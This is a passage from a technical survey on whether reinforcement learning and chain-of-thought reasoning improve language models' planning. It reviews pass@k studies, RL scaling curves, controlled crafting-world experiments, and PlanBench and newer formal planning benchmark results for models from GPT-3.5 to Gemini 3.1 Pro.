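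In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms, including GRPO and PPO, produced similar results.

Lucky guesses could produce such a result in mathematics, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and at least one chain was valid for 24 of them. On AIME, at least one chain was valid for five of six problems, leaving out one ambiguous case. Guessing does not plausibly explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass every test.

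They also argue that the base model was already likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. The evidence for this is more limited, because the analysis used only two AIME problems, with 16 answers each from the base and trained models.

Distilling R1 into a 7-billion-parameter model did raise the curve at every $k$. DeepSeek's results also favour distillation. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 72.6% on AIME, while a model of the same size scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

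*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds to Yue and colleagues with a modified method. The method uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the edge of what the base model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. But this is hard to count as a refutation, because Yue and colleagues already held that a teacher can add new ways of reasoning, and the new solutions may have come from the teacher.

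Yue and colleagues left open whether a much longer training run might eventually overtake the base model. Their own run gives some reason to doubt it, because pass@256 fell as training went on. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large $k$. All of their trained models were much smaller than R1-Zero, so these results may not apply to it.

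Pass@k is also a problematic measure of the limit of a model's ability. With enough attempts, even a program that typed random tokens would eventually write a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues concede. They reply that their values of $k$, up to 1,024, are within practical reach. That is true if a checker can identify the correct attempt. Without one, the usual method is to take the most common answer, which raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 attempts.

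Current evidence suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning of the kind Yue and colleagues tested mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. Greater reliability can still make a very large difference on long tasks. Suppose a job required solving ten problems in a row, each as hard as a typical AIME problem, with no retries. The base model, which solves 15.6% of such problems, would finish the job about once in 100 million tries. R1-Zero, which solves 77.9%, would finish about 8% of the time. Someone who saw only the finished jobs would reasonably conclude that the trained model had gained a new ability.

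### How scores grow with training compute

DeepSeek's curve comes from one large run. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a general rule that would predict the result of a long run from its early part. They modelled the share of problems a model solves after an amount of training compute $C$ as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

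where $R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ controls how steep the curve is. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in an updated edition, puts the cost of these experiments at more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

The formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The curve starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. With $B = 1$, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 80% scores 25.5% at a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 50% at $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 74.5% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$. The apparent take-off in this case comes from the logarithmic axis. The fraction simplifies to $C/(C+C_{\text{mid}})$, so on an ordinary axis the gains are fastest at the very beginning and slow down from there. The curve starts slowly on an ordinary axis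 only if $B$ is greater than 1.

Khatri and colleagues exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours from their fits because early training is less regular. Their formula therefore provides little evidence about whether anything abrupt happens at the start. They also test on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the curve does not measure transfer to other tasks.

Model size strongly affects the curve. According to the survey, a much larger model used a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match and then pass an 8-billion-parameter one. Runs that mixed mathematics and code followed an S-shaped curve in each subject.

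*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) questions how much of the S-curve most developers will ever see. It argues that the levelling-off usually comes only late in training, beyond most compute budgets, and compares the S-curve with a simpler rule in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of compute and $R_0$ is the score at that amount. Both rules fit the observed scores with an average $R^2$ above 0.99. Because both fit so well, the data cannot show where the ceiling is or whether a run is close to it. The straight-line rule must fail eventually, since no score can exceed 100%.

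Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to twice the compute used for the fit, which is a short extrapolation. Predictions for coding and planning were more erratic, which the paper attributes to noise in training. The smooth fitted curves are good evidence against sudden jumps in mathematics within the range measured, and weaker evidence against them in planning.

### Transfer beyond mathematics and code

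If reasoning is a general precondition for planning, training on mathematics should help with other multi-step work. DeepSeek's own scores allow a rough check of this. DeepSeek-V3 is the company's ordinary chat model, built on the same base model as R1-Zero and R1.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
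| FRAMES (questions about long documents) | 73.3% | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |

R1-Zero scores about twice as high as V3 in mathematics but fixes barely more software bugs. Its improvement on long documents is better evidence of transfer. It does far worse than V3 on code editing, perhaps because the test requires edits in an exact format and R1-Zero is poor at following instructions. Even the base model scores higher on instruction following, at 58.6%.

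V3 had its own further training, so the table compares two kinds of training rather than reasoning training with none. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gain on real software to having done little reinforcement learning on such tasks, because testing a fix takes a long time. R1's later gains fit this explanation. Its code-editing score rose from 25.6% to 44.8% at the stage when they added software-engineering examples and general text.

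None of these tests requires much long-range planning. For the software bugs, DeepSeek used a harness called Agentless, which sets the order of the main stages so the model does not have to. R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. This shows that strong mathematical reasoning did not give R1 the ability to use tools. It does not show that good reasoners plan badly, since nobody had trained R1 to use tools.

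*A taxonomy for next-generation reasoning models*, a mid-2025 essay from Interconnects, predicts that reasoning skills will transfer only partly to planning. It divides planning into strategy, which means choosing a good overall direction, and abstraction, which means breaking the work into pieces the model can handle. The essay does not expect planning to emerge just from training on hard multi-step tasks. In its view, developers will have to supply examples of good plans first and then use reinforcement learning to refine planning, though some of the ability should carry over from mathematics and code. It also credits o3's success at finding obscure facts online mainly to persistent searching, and very little to planning. These are a practitioner's judgements, and the essay offers no experiment that isolates transfer.

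DeepSeek's comparison also can't show whether an improvement in planning after mathematical training is a new skill or an existing one that has become more reliable, because the base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which surely included many plans. To distinguish the two, researchers need a model whose pretraining data they chose themselves, and planning problems that they know were not in its training data.

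## A controlled experiment on how models learn to plan

In the July 2026 preprint *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text the researchers had generated, so they knew exactly which plans each model had seen. They tested whether writing out intermediate steps helps a model plan, and whether a model that has learned single steps can join them into longer plans.

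### The crafting worlds

The tasks resemble crafting in a video game. The model starts with an inventory of items and has to make a target item by combining them, one combination per turn. The tasks are set in three worlds, themed around fantasy alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly. Each world has 200 item categories in five levels, with 20 item names per category, and the recipes apply to categories. Here is part of the recipe graph for one alchemy task, whose target is a Star Elixir.

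| Product | Ingredients |
|---|---|
| Star Elixir | Ruby Matrix + Unicorn Matrix |
| Ruby Matrix | Nymph Gel + Quartz Solution |
| Nymph Gel | Mithril Nugget + Sylph Thread |
| Quartz Solution | Crystalgrain + Glowfern |

Making the Ruby Matrix from raw materials takes three actions, because the model has to make the gel and the solution before it can combine them. The Unicorn Matrix has its own recipe. The inventory also contains a few items that the task doesn't need. The prompt lists each item's category but not the recipes, so the model must have learned those in training.

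Short tasks take one to five actions, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine to twelve. A run fails if the model hasn't made the target within 20 turns. The researchers used 160 test tasks of each length in each world, with eight attempts per task. The scores below are the average share of attempts that succeeded, unless stated otherwise.

The models had 100 million parameters, about 1/1,750 of GPT-3's size, and the training corpus contained about 590 million tokens. This small scale makes it possible to control everything the models read, but the results may not hold for models trained on the web. Even the long tasks are short compared with software engineering tasks, and the recipes never change or fail unpredictably.

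### Writing out the steps before acting

Men and colleagues trained one model to name the next two ingredients directly and another to write a chain of thought first. In the alchemy example, the second model starts from the Star Elixir, recalls its recipe, and finds neither ingredient in the inventory. It then recalls the recipe for the Ruby Matrix and continues down the graph until it reaches a product whose ingredients are available. The researchers call this an internalised world model, meaning that the model works out how actions would change the state of the world before it acts.

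On short tasks, the chain of thought raised the score from 89.5% to 98.9%. The gain was 39.3 percentage points on medium-length tasks and 45.8 on long ones. The direct model learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower score.

Written reasoning helps a lot with longer plans but isn't necessary for short ones. It's less clear which part of the reasoning helps. Working backwards from a goal through its missing ingredients is itself planning, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of planning from that of keeping track of the state. It also doesn't show that reasoning learned elsewhere, for example in mathematics, would help. The reasoning model wrote about seven times as many tokens per turn, which gave it more computation. A control model that wrote equally long but irrelevant text would help to separate the effect of this extra computation from that of the reasoning itself.

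Gupta, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), in *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models*, tested state prediction separately by training small models to predict the next state of a planning puzzle instead of the next action. They then gave the models larger puzzles than any in training. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the best state-predicting model solved 50% of the larger puzzles, while the best action-predicting model solved 13%. Predicting states also did better in VisitAll (100% against 64%), but worse in Gripper (42% against 79%), and both approaches failed in Logistics. The state predictors had help from a conventional program, which listed the legal next states and chose the one closest to the prediction, so they could never make an illegal move.

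A model's knowledge of the effects of actions may also be specific to one kind of problem. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) describes a model that predicts next states accurately on problems from its training but performs close to chance in domains absent from its training.

Models can also track a state without writing it down. In *A Close Look at World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) trained Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, on plans that contained only actions. A linear classifier could then predict from the network's internal activity whether an action was legal and whether some facts about the state were true. The direct model in the crafting worlds may have done some similar unwritten reasoning, so its success on short tasks doesn't show that it planned without reasoning.

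### Joining single steps into long plans

Men and colleagues next varied the length of the training tasks. All of these models wrote a chain of thought and were trained for the same number of training steps.

| Training tasks | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short only | 89.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Short, 5% of middle | 92.5% | 45.1% | 0.8% |
| Short, 50% of middle | 91.3% | 48.7% | 0.8% |
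| Short, all middle | 98.0% | 87.7% | 1.7% |
| Short, all middle, 50% of long | 98.2% | 88.1% | 74.8% |

A model trained only on short tasks almost never completed a medium-length one. Adding 5% of the available medium-length tasks to its training data, where they made up about 2% of the total, raised its score on such tasks from 0.4% to 45.1%. Adding 5% of the long tasks raised the share of long tasks solved at least once in eight attempts to 11.5%.

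Compounding errors are too small to explain the initial failure. Even on the pessimistic assumption that every short task needed only one action, a score of 89.8% would mean a step accuracy of 0.898, and an eight-step task would succeed with probability $0.898^8 \approx 0.42$. The actual score on tasks of six to eight steps was a hundred times lower. After a few correct actions, a middle task becomes much like a short one, which the model can usually solve. The model therefore probably fails in the first few turns, when the chain of missing ingredients is longer than any it has seen.

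He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, offer a mathematical account of this. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error rate on single steps like those in its training. They show that its chance of failing a task of $T$ steps satisfies

$$P(\text{failure}) \le C\,\varepsilon$$

where $C$ measures how well the single-step training covered the situations that come up during the longer task. If the coverage is ideal, $C = T$, so a model with a 1% error rate fails a 20-step task at most 20% of the time. But suppose that one situation comes up in every long task and made up only a thousandth of the training. Then $C$ is at least 1,000, the bound is above 1, and low error on single steps guarantees nothing.

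The same pattern appeared in their experiments with much larger models. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, either on single operations, such as inserting one number into a list, or on sequences of operations. Training on single operations carried over poorly to sequences, while training on sequences improved or preserved performance on single operations. The gap was widest on problems that required working on several branches and then merging the results. On these, the performance of the model trained on single operations fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. Results were similar for 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from two other families on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, and in a small pilot test on calling software tools.

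*RoboHiMan* (2025) found a similar problem in robots. Models trained only on single manipulation skills failed at tasks that combined them. Without a separate planner, performance on combined tasks stayed near zero even when the training data included demonstrations of those tasks.

Other experiments found more transfer to longer problems. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studies Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% with six, given 32 attempts at each. However, the training puzzles already required several steps, so the model had practised combining steps. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models learned single skills first and then trained by reinforcement learning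 on tasks that combined them. These models generalised better to unfamiliar tasks than models that had learned the combined tasks directly from worked examples. Learning component skills seems to be useful preparation for long plans, but models still need practice in combining them.

It is hard to say how much practice is enough. Men and colleagues describe the effect of adding a few longer examples, with model size fixed, as a sudden jump. The six models that had seen any middle tasks scored either 42–49% or 86–88% on them. Oddly, adding 5% of the long tasks to the corpus that had produced a score of 87.7% lowered the score to 41.6%. Zhao and colleagues found that identical models with different random seeds can split into two groups like this when they learn addition. There is only one result for each corpus, so some of the apparent effect of the data may be luck. The difference between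 models that saw no middle tasks and models that saw some is more convincing, because both models trained only on short tasks scored below 1%.

### Bad examples

Real-world training data contains mistakes, so Men and colleagues mixed bad examples into the corpus. In these examples, the model picks items from the inventory without reasoning first. In one, it combines two items that make nothing and is still guessing when it reaches the 20-turn limit.

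With only good examples, the average score across the three task lengths was 79.3%. With equal numbers of good and bad examples it fell to 26.1%, and with twice as many bad as good it fell to 15.2%. With the equal mix, the score was 68.1% on short tasks, but only 9.3% on medium-length tasks and 0.9% on long ones.

The researchers attribute this to errors that build up over a long task. Almost no successful runs contained a wrong step, so the models hardly ever recovered from a mistake, even though the turn limit allowed several. Men and colleagues recommend adding examples that start from an error and show how to correct it.

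Imperfect plans aren't always harmful. Emami and colleagues found that a model usually learned the rules of a planning puzzle better from random moves than from optimal plans, because random moves reach more of the possible states. But those moves were all legal, so they correctly showed what each action does, whereas the bad examples in the crafting worlds mostly taught the model to guess.

### When further training helps

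Men and colleagues then tried to repair these models with two kinds of further training, using only alchemy tasks. One was GRPO, with a reward only for making the target. The other was on-policy distillation, in which the model makes its own attempts and a stronger teacher model provides feedback on every token. Training minimises

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(p_{k,t}\,\|\,q_{k,t}\big)$$

where $p_{k,t}$ is the student's probability distribution over the next token at position $t$ of turn $k$, and $q_{k,t}$ is the teacher's. The term $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two distributions match. GRPO gives one score for a whole run, while distillation can correct the exact point at which the student went wrong.

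| Good : bad examples in pretraining | Before | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on long tasks | Distillation on short tasks | Distillation on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
| 1 : 1 | 26.1% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.7% | 41.3% |
| 1 : 2 | 15.2% | 22.6% | 13.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |

The researchers divide these results into three regions. Further training is unnecessary when the pretraining examples were all good, since neither method changes much. Further training is effective with the even mixture, because the model already reasons properly some of the time and learns to do so more often. With mostly bad examples and long training tasks, GRPO is unsupported, because the model almost never succeeds and so almost never gets a reward. Distillation still works under those conditions.

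The teacher had an unusual advantage, however, because its training data included the test tasks. It scored 100%, while a real teacher would make mistakes. Distillation also made the student's attempts less varied. With the even mixture and long training tasks, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 44.0% to 54.7% with GRPO, but only to 46.4% with distillation. Neither method fully repaired the damage from bad pretraining. Models that started from the even mixture scored at most about 12% on long tasks, compared with nearly 60% for models pretrained only on good examples.

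Men and colleagues think further training mainly brings out reasoning patterns already present in the pretraining data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) are more willing to call the gains new abilities. They pretrained models of the same size on word problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. They found that reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model sometimes solved, also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations. The base model almost never solved these longer problems, even in 128 attempts. The gains vanished when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

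Reasoning habits can also carry over from one world to another. In a related experiment, a teacher that knew only alchemy raised a student's score on middle-length farming tasks from 34.9% to 52.6%, even though the teacher scored zero on farming itself. The student already knew the farming recipes, and the training made it reason about them more often instead of guessing. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning could extend long chains of reasoning to a new setting if at least 1% of the pretraining data covered that setting's basic operations, but failed to do so if the share was 0.1% or less.

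Good reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge of the recipes. Men and colleagues also trained a teacher on a different set of recipes for the same alchemy products. This teacher also scored 100%, but learning from it lowered the student's score on middle-length alchemy tasks from 13.0% to 6.1%. A teacher that shared the student's recipes raised the score to 42.2%. The student improved at first with the mismatched teacher too, because it picked up the teacher's way of reasoning. Its performance collapsed later, when training began to disrupt the recipes it knew without fully teaching it the new ones.

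## Formal planning tests, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

The small models in the crafting worlds had to remember their recipes from training. In a formal planning task, the prompt includes every rule, so missing knowledge can't explain a failure. Researchers have tested commercial language models on such tasks since 2022. For two years the models did badly, and one group of planning researchers concluded that they could not plan at all. The best recent model solves slightly more tasks than the best conventional planning program in the same test.

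### A task with three blocks

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, define a planning task by an initial state, a set of possible actions and a goal. A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as "block B is on the table". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. If the preconditions of action $a$ hold in state $s$, the action leads to the state

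$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

where $\text{del}(a)$ contains the facts that the action makes false and $\text{add}(a)$ the facts that it makes true. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

The usual example is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down on the table, or stack it on another block. A block must be clear, with nothing on top of it, before the hand can take it or put another block on it. The precondition for putting down block C, for example, is that the hand is holding C. Afterwards, C is on the table and clear, and the hand is empty and no longer holding C.

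Suppose C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C.

| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Hand holds C, A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A is on B, which is on C |

Even with three blocks, working on one half of the goal at a time goes wrong. If the hand puts A on B first, B can't move onto C until A comes off. If it puts B on C first, A ends up at the bottom of the tower. A good planner has to notice both problems before the first move.

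A program called a validator checks the plan by applying the actions in order, and rejects the whole plan if any precondition fails. A plan that picked up A in step 1 would fail because C is on top of A. This makes the test much stricter than asking a person whether a plan seems reasonable.

Blocksworld is decades old, so a model's training data may include many solutions, and words like "unstack" hint at what to do. PlanBench therefore includes versions of its tasks that replace the names with misleading words or random strings but keep the rules the same. The change does not affect a conventional planner, which treats names as arbitrary labels.

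### The case that language models cannot plan

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), from the group behind PlanBench, argued that language models can't plan by themselves. On average, about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. Changing the names of the actions and objects in the problems lowered the scores further, which suggested that the models were retrieving plans similar to ones they had read. Fine-tuning and chain-of-thought prompting did not help much.

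Some of their argument was theoretical. A language model takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the question is, so they thought it could not do principled reasoning on its own. That is a fair point about one token, but a model can write more tokens for a harder problem. The group's reply, that the extra tokens change the prompt, doesn't show that writing them involves no reasoning.

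They also reported that GPT-4 could not check its own work. On graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, it was no better at verifying solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended with a wrong one. An agent that can't recognise its own errors is less autonomous because it needs someone else to find them.

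Kambhampati and colleagues thought that many researchers who reported successful planning had confused knowledge about plans with plans that work. A model can list what a wedding needs without making sure the caterer and the band don't need the same room at the same time. Other researchers had chosen tasks where such conflicts rarely arise, or had relied on a person to fix them.

### OpenAI's o1

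The same group tested OpenAI's preview of o1 within a week of its release. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) used PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 steps. A longer study, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), soon followed. The scores below are for prompts without a worked example.

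| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% | 3.5% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

Earlier models had scored zero with random names. In Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, o1-preview solved 94% of problems with ordinary names and 52% with random ones.

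The large Llama model, which had no comparable reasoning training, did better than o1-mini on Blocksworld with ordinary names. When the names were misleading, Llama solved almost nothing, while o1-mini solved about a fifth of the problems. A high score on familiar Blocksworld is therefore weak evidence of reasoning, and the renamed versions distinguish the two kinds of model much better. The gap between o1-mini and o1-preview also shows that reasoning models can differ greatly.

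Reasoning training didn't make o1-preview reliable on longer plans. It solved 97.8% of the easy problems but only 23.6% of 110 larger ones with ordinary names, each needing at least 20 steps. A constant error rate per step would not explain so large a drop. Even if every easy problem had needed only two steps, the model's accuracy per step would be about 98.9%, and it would complete a 40-step plan about 64% of the time. One possible cause is a limit on the chain of thought, since Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the number of hidden reasoning tokens levelled off on longer problems.

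They also made 100 problems unsolvable by adding a condition that contradicted the rest of the goal. The model identified 27 of these as unsolvable but produced a full, unworkable plan for 54. When problems used random names, it also wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones as unsolvable.

Running 100 problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $0.65 with GPT-4o. Fast Downward, a free conventional planner, solved every problem in the original set on a personal computer, taking about a quarter of a second for each.

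The group did not think these results refuted its earlier position. It classed o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", and speculated that o1's architecture was fundamentally different. This was a reasonable guess in 2024, since OpenAI had disclosed little. DeepSeek-R1 later matched o1's mathematics scores closely by training an ordinary language model with reinforcement learning. The claim that language models can't plan now holds, at most, for models without such training.

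### 360 new tasks

PlanBench's original problems are small, and by 2025 they had been public for three years. For *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Besides Blocksworld, the domains include serving sandwiches to children with allergies, running a lift, coordinating planetary rovers and delivering packages by truck. The Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks. The study first appeared in November 2025, and a later revision added older and newer models.

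Each model had one attempt per task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the rules, the task, a checklist of common mistakes, and two solved examples from other domains. A validator checked every plan.

| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | unaffected by names |

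Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best classical planner when the tasks used ordinary names, and nearly as many when the names were random. Switching to random names reduced the number of tasks solved by about a quarter for GPT-5 but only about 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the first version of the study, GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and LAMA, a strong classical planner, solved 204, but the results differed greatly between domains.

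| Domain | GPT-5 | LAMA |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 45 | 15 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches) | 38 | 18 |
| Miconic (lift) | 35 | 45 |
| Transport | 27 | 33 |
| Blocksworld | 21 | 28 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 15 | 21 |
| Rovers | 14 | 34 |
| Floortile (painting floors) | 10 | 10 |

GPT-5 matched LAMA's total because it did better in Spanner and Childsnack. In the other six domains together, it solved 122 tasks against LAMA's 171. In Spanner, an agent has to collect spanners and then tighten nuts at a gate, and the simple rule of picking up every spanner on the way works for tasks of any size. LAMA searches through possible sequences of actions, which can take very long even when such a rule exists. A model that has worked out the rule only has to apply it. Working out and applying a rule is still good planning, but it is little evidence of how well a model would handle problems like Rovers,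 where several vehicles must share the work.

In the first version of the study, the models produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps, and the longest plan in the revised version has 1,729. This is a large improvement on o1-preview, which mostly failed beyond 28 steps. If errors are independent and never repaired, a model needs a step accuracy of about 0.9986 to finish a 500-step plan half the time.

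Models can still rely on memory when the names are random, because they recognised four of the eight domains anyway. Once a model identifies a set of actions with random names as Blocksworld, it can use any strategies it learned in training for that puzzle. It still can't retrieve the answer to a new task from memory, and to recognise the domain it has to compare the preconditions and effects with those of a known puzzle. But high scores with random names don't show that a model could plan equally well under rules that nobody has written about.

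Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 155 tasks with ordinary names and 146 with random ones, but used many more reasoning tokens on the latter. Corrêa and colleagues think the extra reasoning compensates for the loss of meaningful names. On Blocksworld, the model's score rose from 21 tasks to 28 with random names. The extra reasoning may have helped, or the rise may be due to chance, since the model attempted each task only once.

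This reasoning is expensive. The first round of tests cost about $100 for GPT-5. LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes or more on specialised chips.

### Whether reasoning training explains the leap

GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues write that this improvement "can likely be attributed" to training for reasoning. The explanation is plausible because GPT-4.1 answers directly, while GPT-5 writes a long chain of thought first.

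The comparison doesn't isolate reasoning, though. OpenAI released the two models about four months apart and has not disclosed how their size and pretraining data differ. The tests also used different sampling settings because GPT-5 accepts only one. All-or-nothing scoring makes the jump between releases look larger, as it did in arithmetic.

DeepSeek-R1 provides better evidence. It first came out three months before GPT-4.1, yet it solved 157 tasks with ordinary names and 93 with random ones, so general progress over time can't explain why GPT-4.1 did so much worse. But the two models come from different companies, so differences in pretraining may still matter. The obvious comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model, but the study didn't include it.

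The o1 results support the same conclusion. GPT-4o solved 35.5% of the small Blocksworld problems and o1-preview solved 97.8%. Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 was built on a modified GPT-4o. If they were right, the two models had roughly the same pretraining, and most of the improvement came from the added reasoning.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of reasoning training from that of the extra text a reasoning model writes. A model with reasoning training that couldn't write out its reasoning might plan no better than GPT-4.1. Men and colleagues did vary the chain of thought directly in their small models, and it helped a great deal on long tasks. Together with the results for commercial models, this makes it likely that reasoning causes much of the improvement in planning, though exactly how much is unknown.

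GPT-4.1 solved none of the 360 tasks with random names. If its true success rate were 1%, that would happen only about 3% of the time, so the true rate is probably lower. With ordinary names it solved 20 tasks, and the large Llama model solved most small Blocksworld problems. Models without reasoning training can evidently produce some valid plans in familiar settings, but almost none when the names are random.

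### How good the plans are

A validator accepts any plan that works. In the three-block example, the hand could stack A on B, take it off again, and then build the right tower, using ten steps instead of six. In one PlanBench example, GPT-4's plan counted as a success even though it moved a red block to the table unnecessarily and used six steps where four would do.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measured how close plans come to the shortest possible. The researchers work at Google DeepMind and tested one of its own models, Gemini 3 Pro, on Blocksworld. They chose problems for which a formula gives the shortest length. Each target block has to go into a single goal tower, and no two targets start in the same tower. Moving a covering block to the table takes two actions, and so does moving a target onto the goal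 tower. The lowest target stays where it is, so the minimum is

$$C_{\text{opt}} = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,\text{depth}(b) + 2(|T|-1)$$

where $T$ is the set of targets and $\text{depth}(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of $b$. One problem has 50 blocks in six towers and asks for block 3 to go on block 16. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second, so the shortest plan takes $2 \times 10 + 2 = 22$ actions. Gemini found it, even though the prompt listed the blocks' positions in scrambled order.

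The researchers then made the problems larger in several ways. In another set, they placed two targets in each tower, which requires a slightly different formula.

| How the problems grow | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest possible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, towers and targets together | 33 | 16 | 16 |
| Taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 |
| More towers, one target in each | 43 | 14 | 9 |
| More towers, two targets in each | 50 | 18 | 5 |

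The success rates look low because many of the problems require more than 1,000 steps. With at most one target per tower, 38 of the 43 valid plans were as short as possible. With two per tower, only 5 of 18 were, and the others were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

That difference affects how much planning the test requires. With one target per tower, the simple rule of clearing each target in turn and stacking it is optimal. The hard part is finding the right blocks in the scrambled list and keeping track of them. With two targets per tower, the best plan moves some blocks straight to the goal tower when their turn comes, which takes more foresight. Gemini usually found a plan that worked but missed these direct moves.

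Bohnet and colleagues emphasise that Gemini solved problems on which classical planners failed, but they gave the planners only 60 seconds per problem, while Corrêa and colleagues gave theirs 30 minutes. The planners might have solved more with a longer limit. On the problems with two targets per tower, LAMA's plans were shorter than Gemini's at eight and ten towers and longer from twelve upwards.

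To test whether Gemini was relying on familiar ideas about towers, the researchers rewrote the problems as changes to an abstract graph. Gemini found the shortest plan for 14 of the 33 problems in which everything grew together, compared with 16 in the original form, so it doesn't seem to need the picture of physical blocks.

Successful runs used about 47 reasoning tokens for each step of the shortest plan, whatever the size of the problem. Failed runs tended to use the most tokens. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model works through the problem one step at a time and fails when the reasoning becomes too long. Part of this pattern may arise because the model drafts the full plan as it reasons, and a longer plan needs a longer draft. The summary of the model's reasoning in their published example includes such a draft.

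### Letting a planner do the search

Kambhampati and colleagues still saw a use for language models in planning. In their LLM-Modulo design, a model proposes a plan, an external program checks it, and the model uses the program's criticisms to try again. In earlier tests, this design had solved 82% of a subset of the Blocksworld problems. Valmeekam and colleagues found that o1 also did better in such a loop, which releases a plan only after it passes the check.

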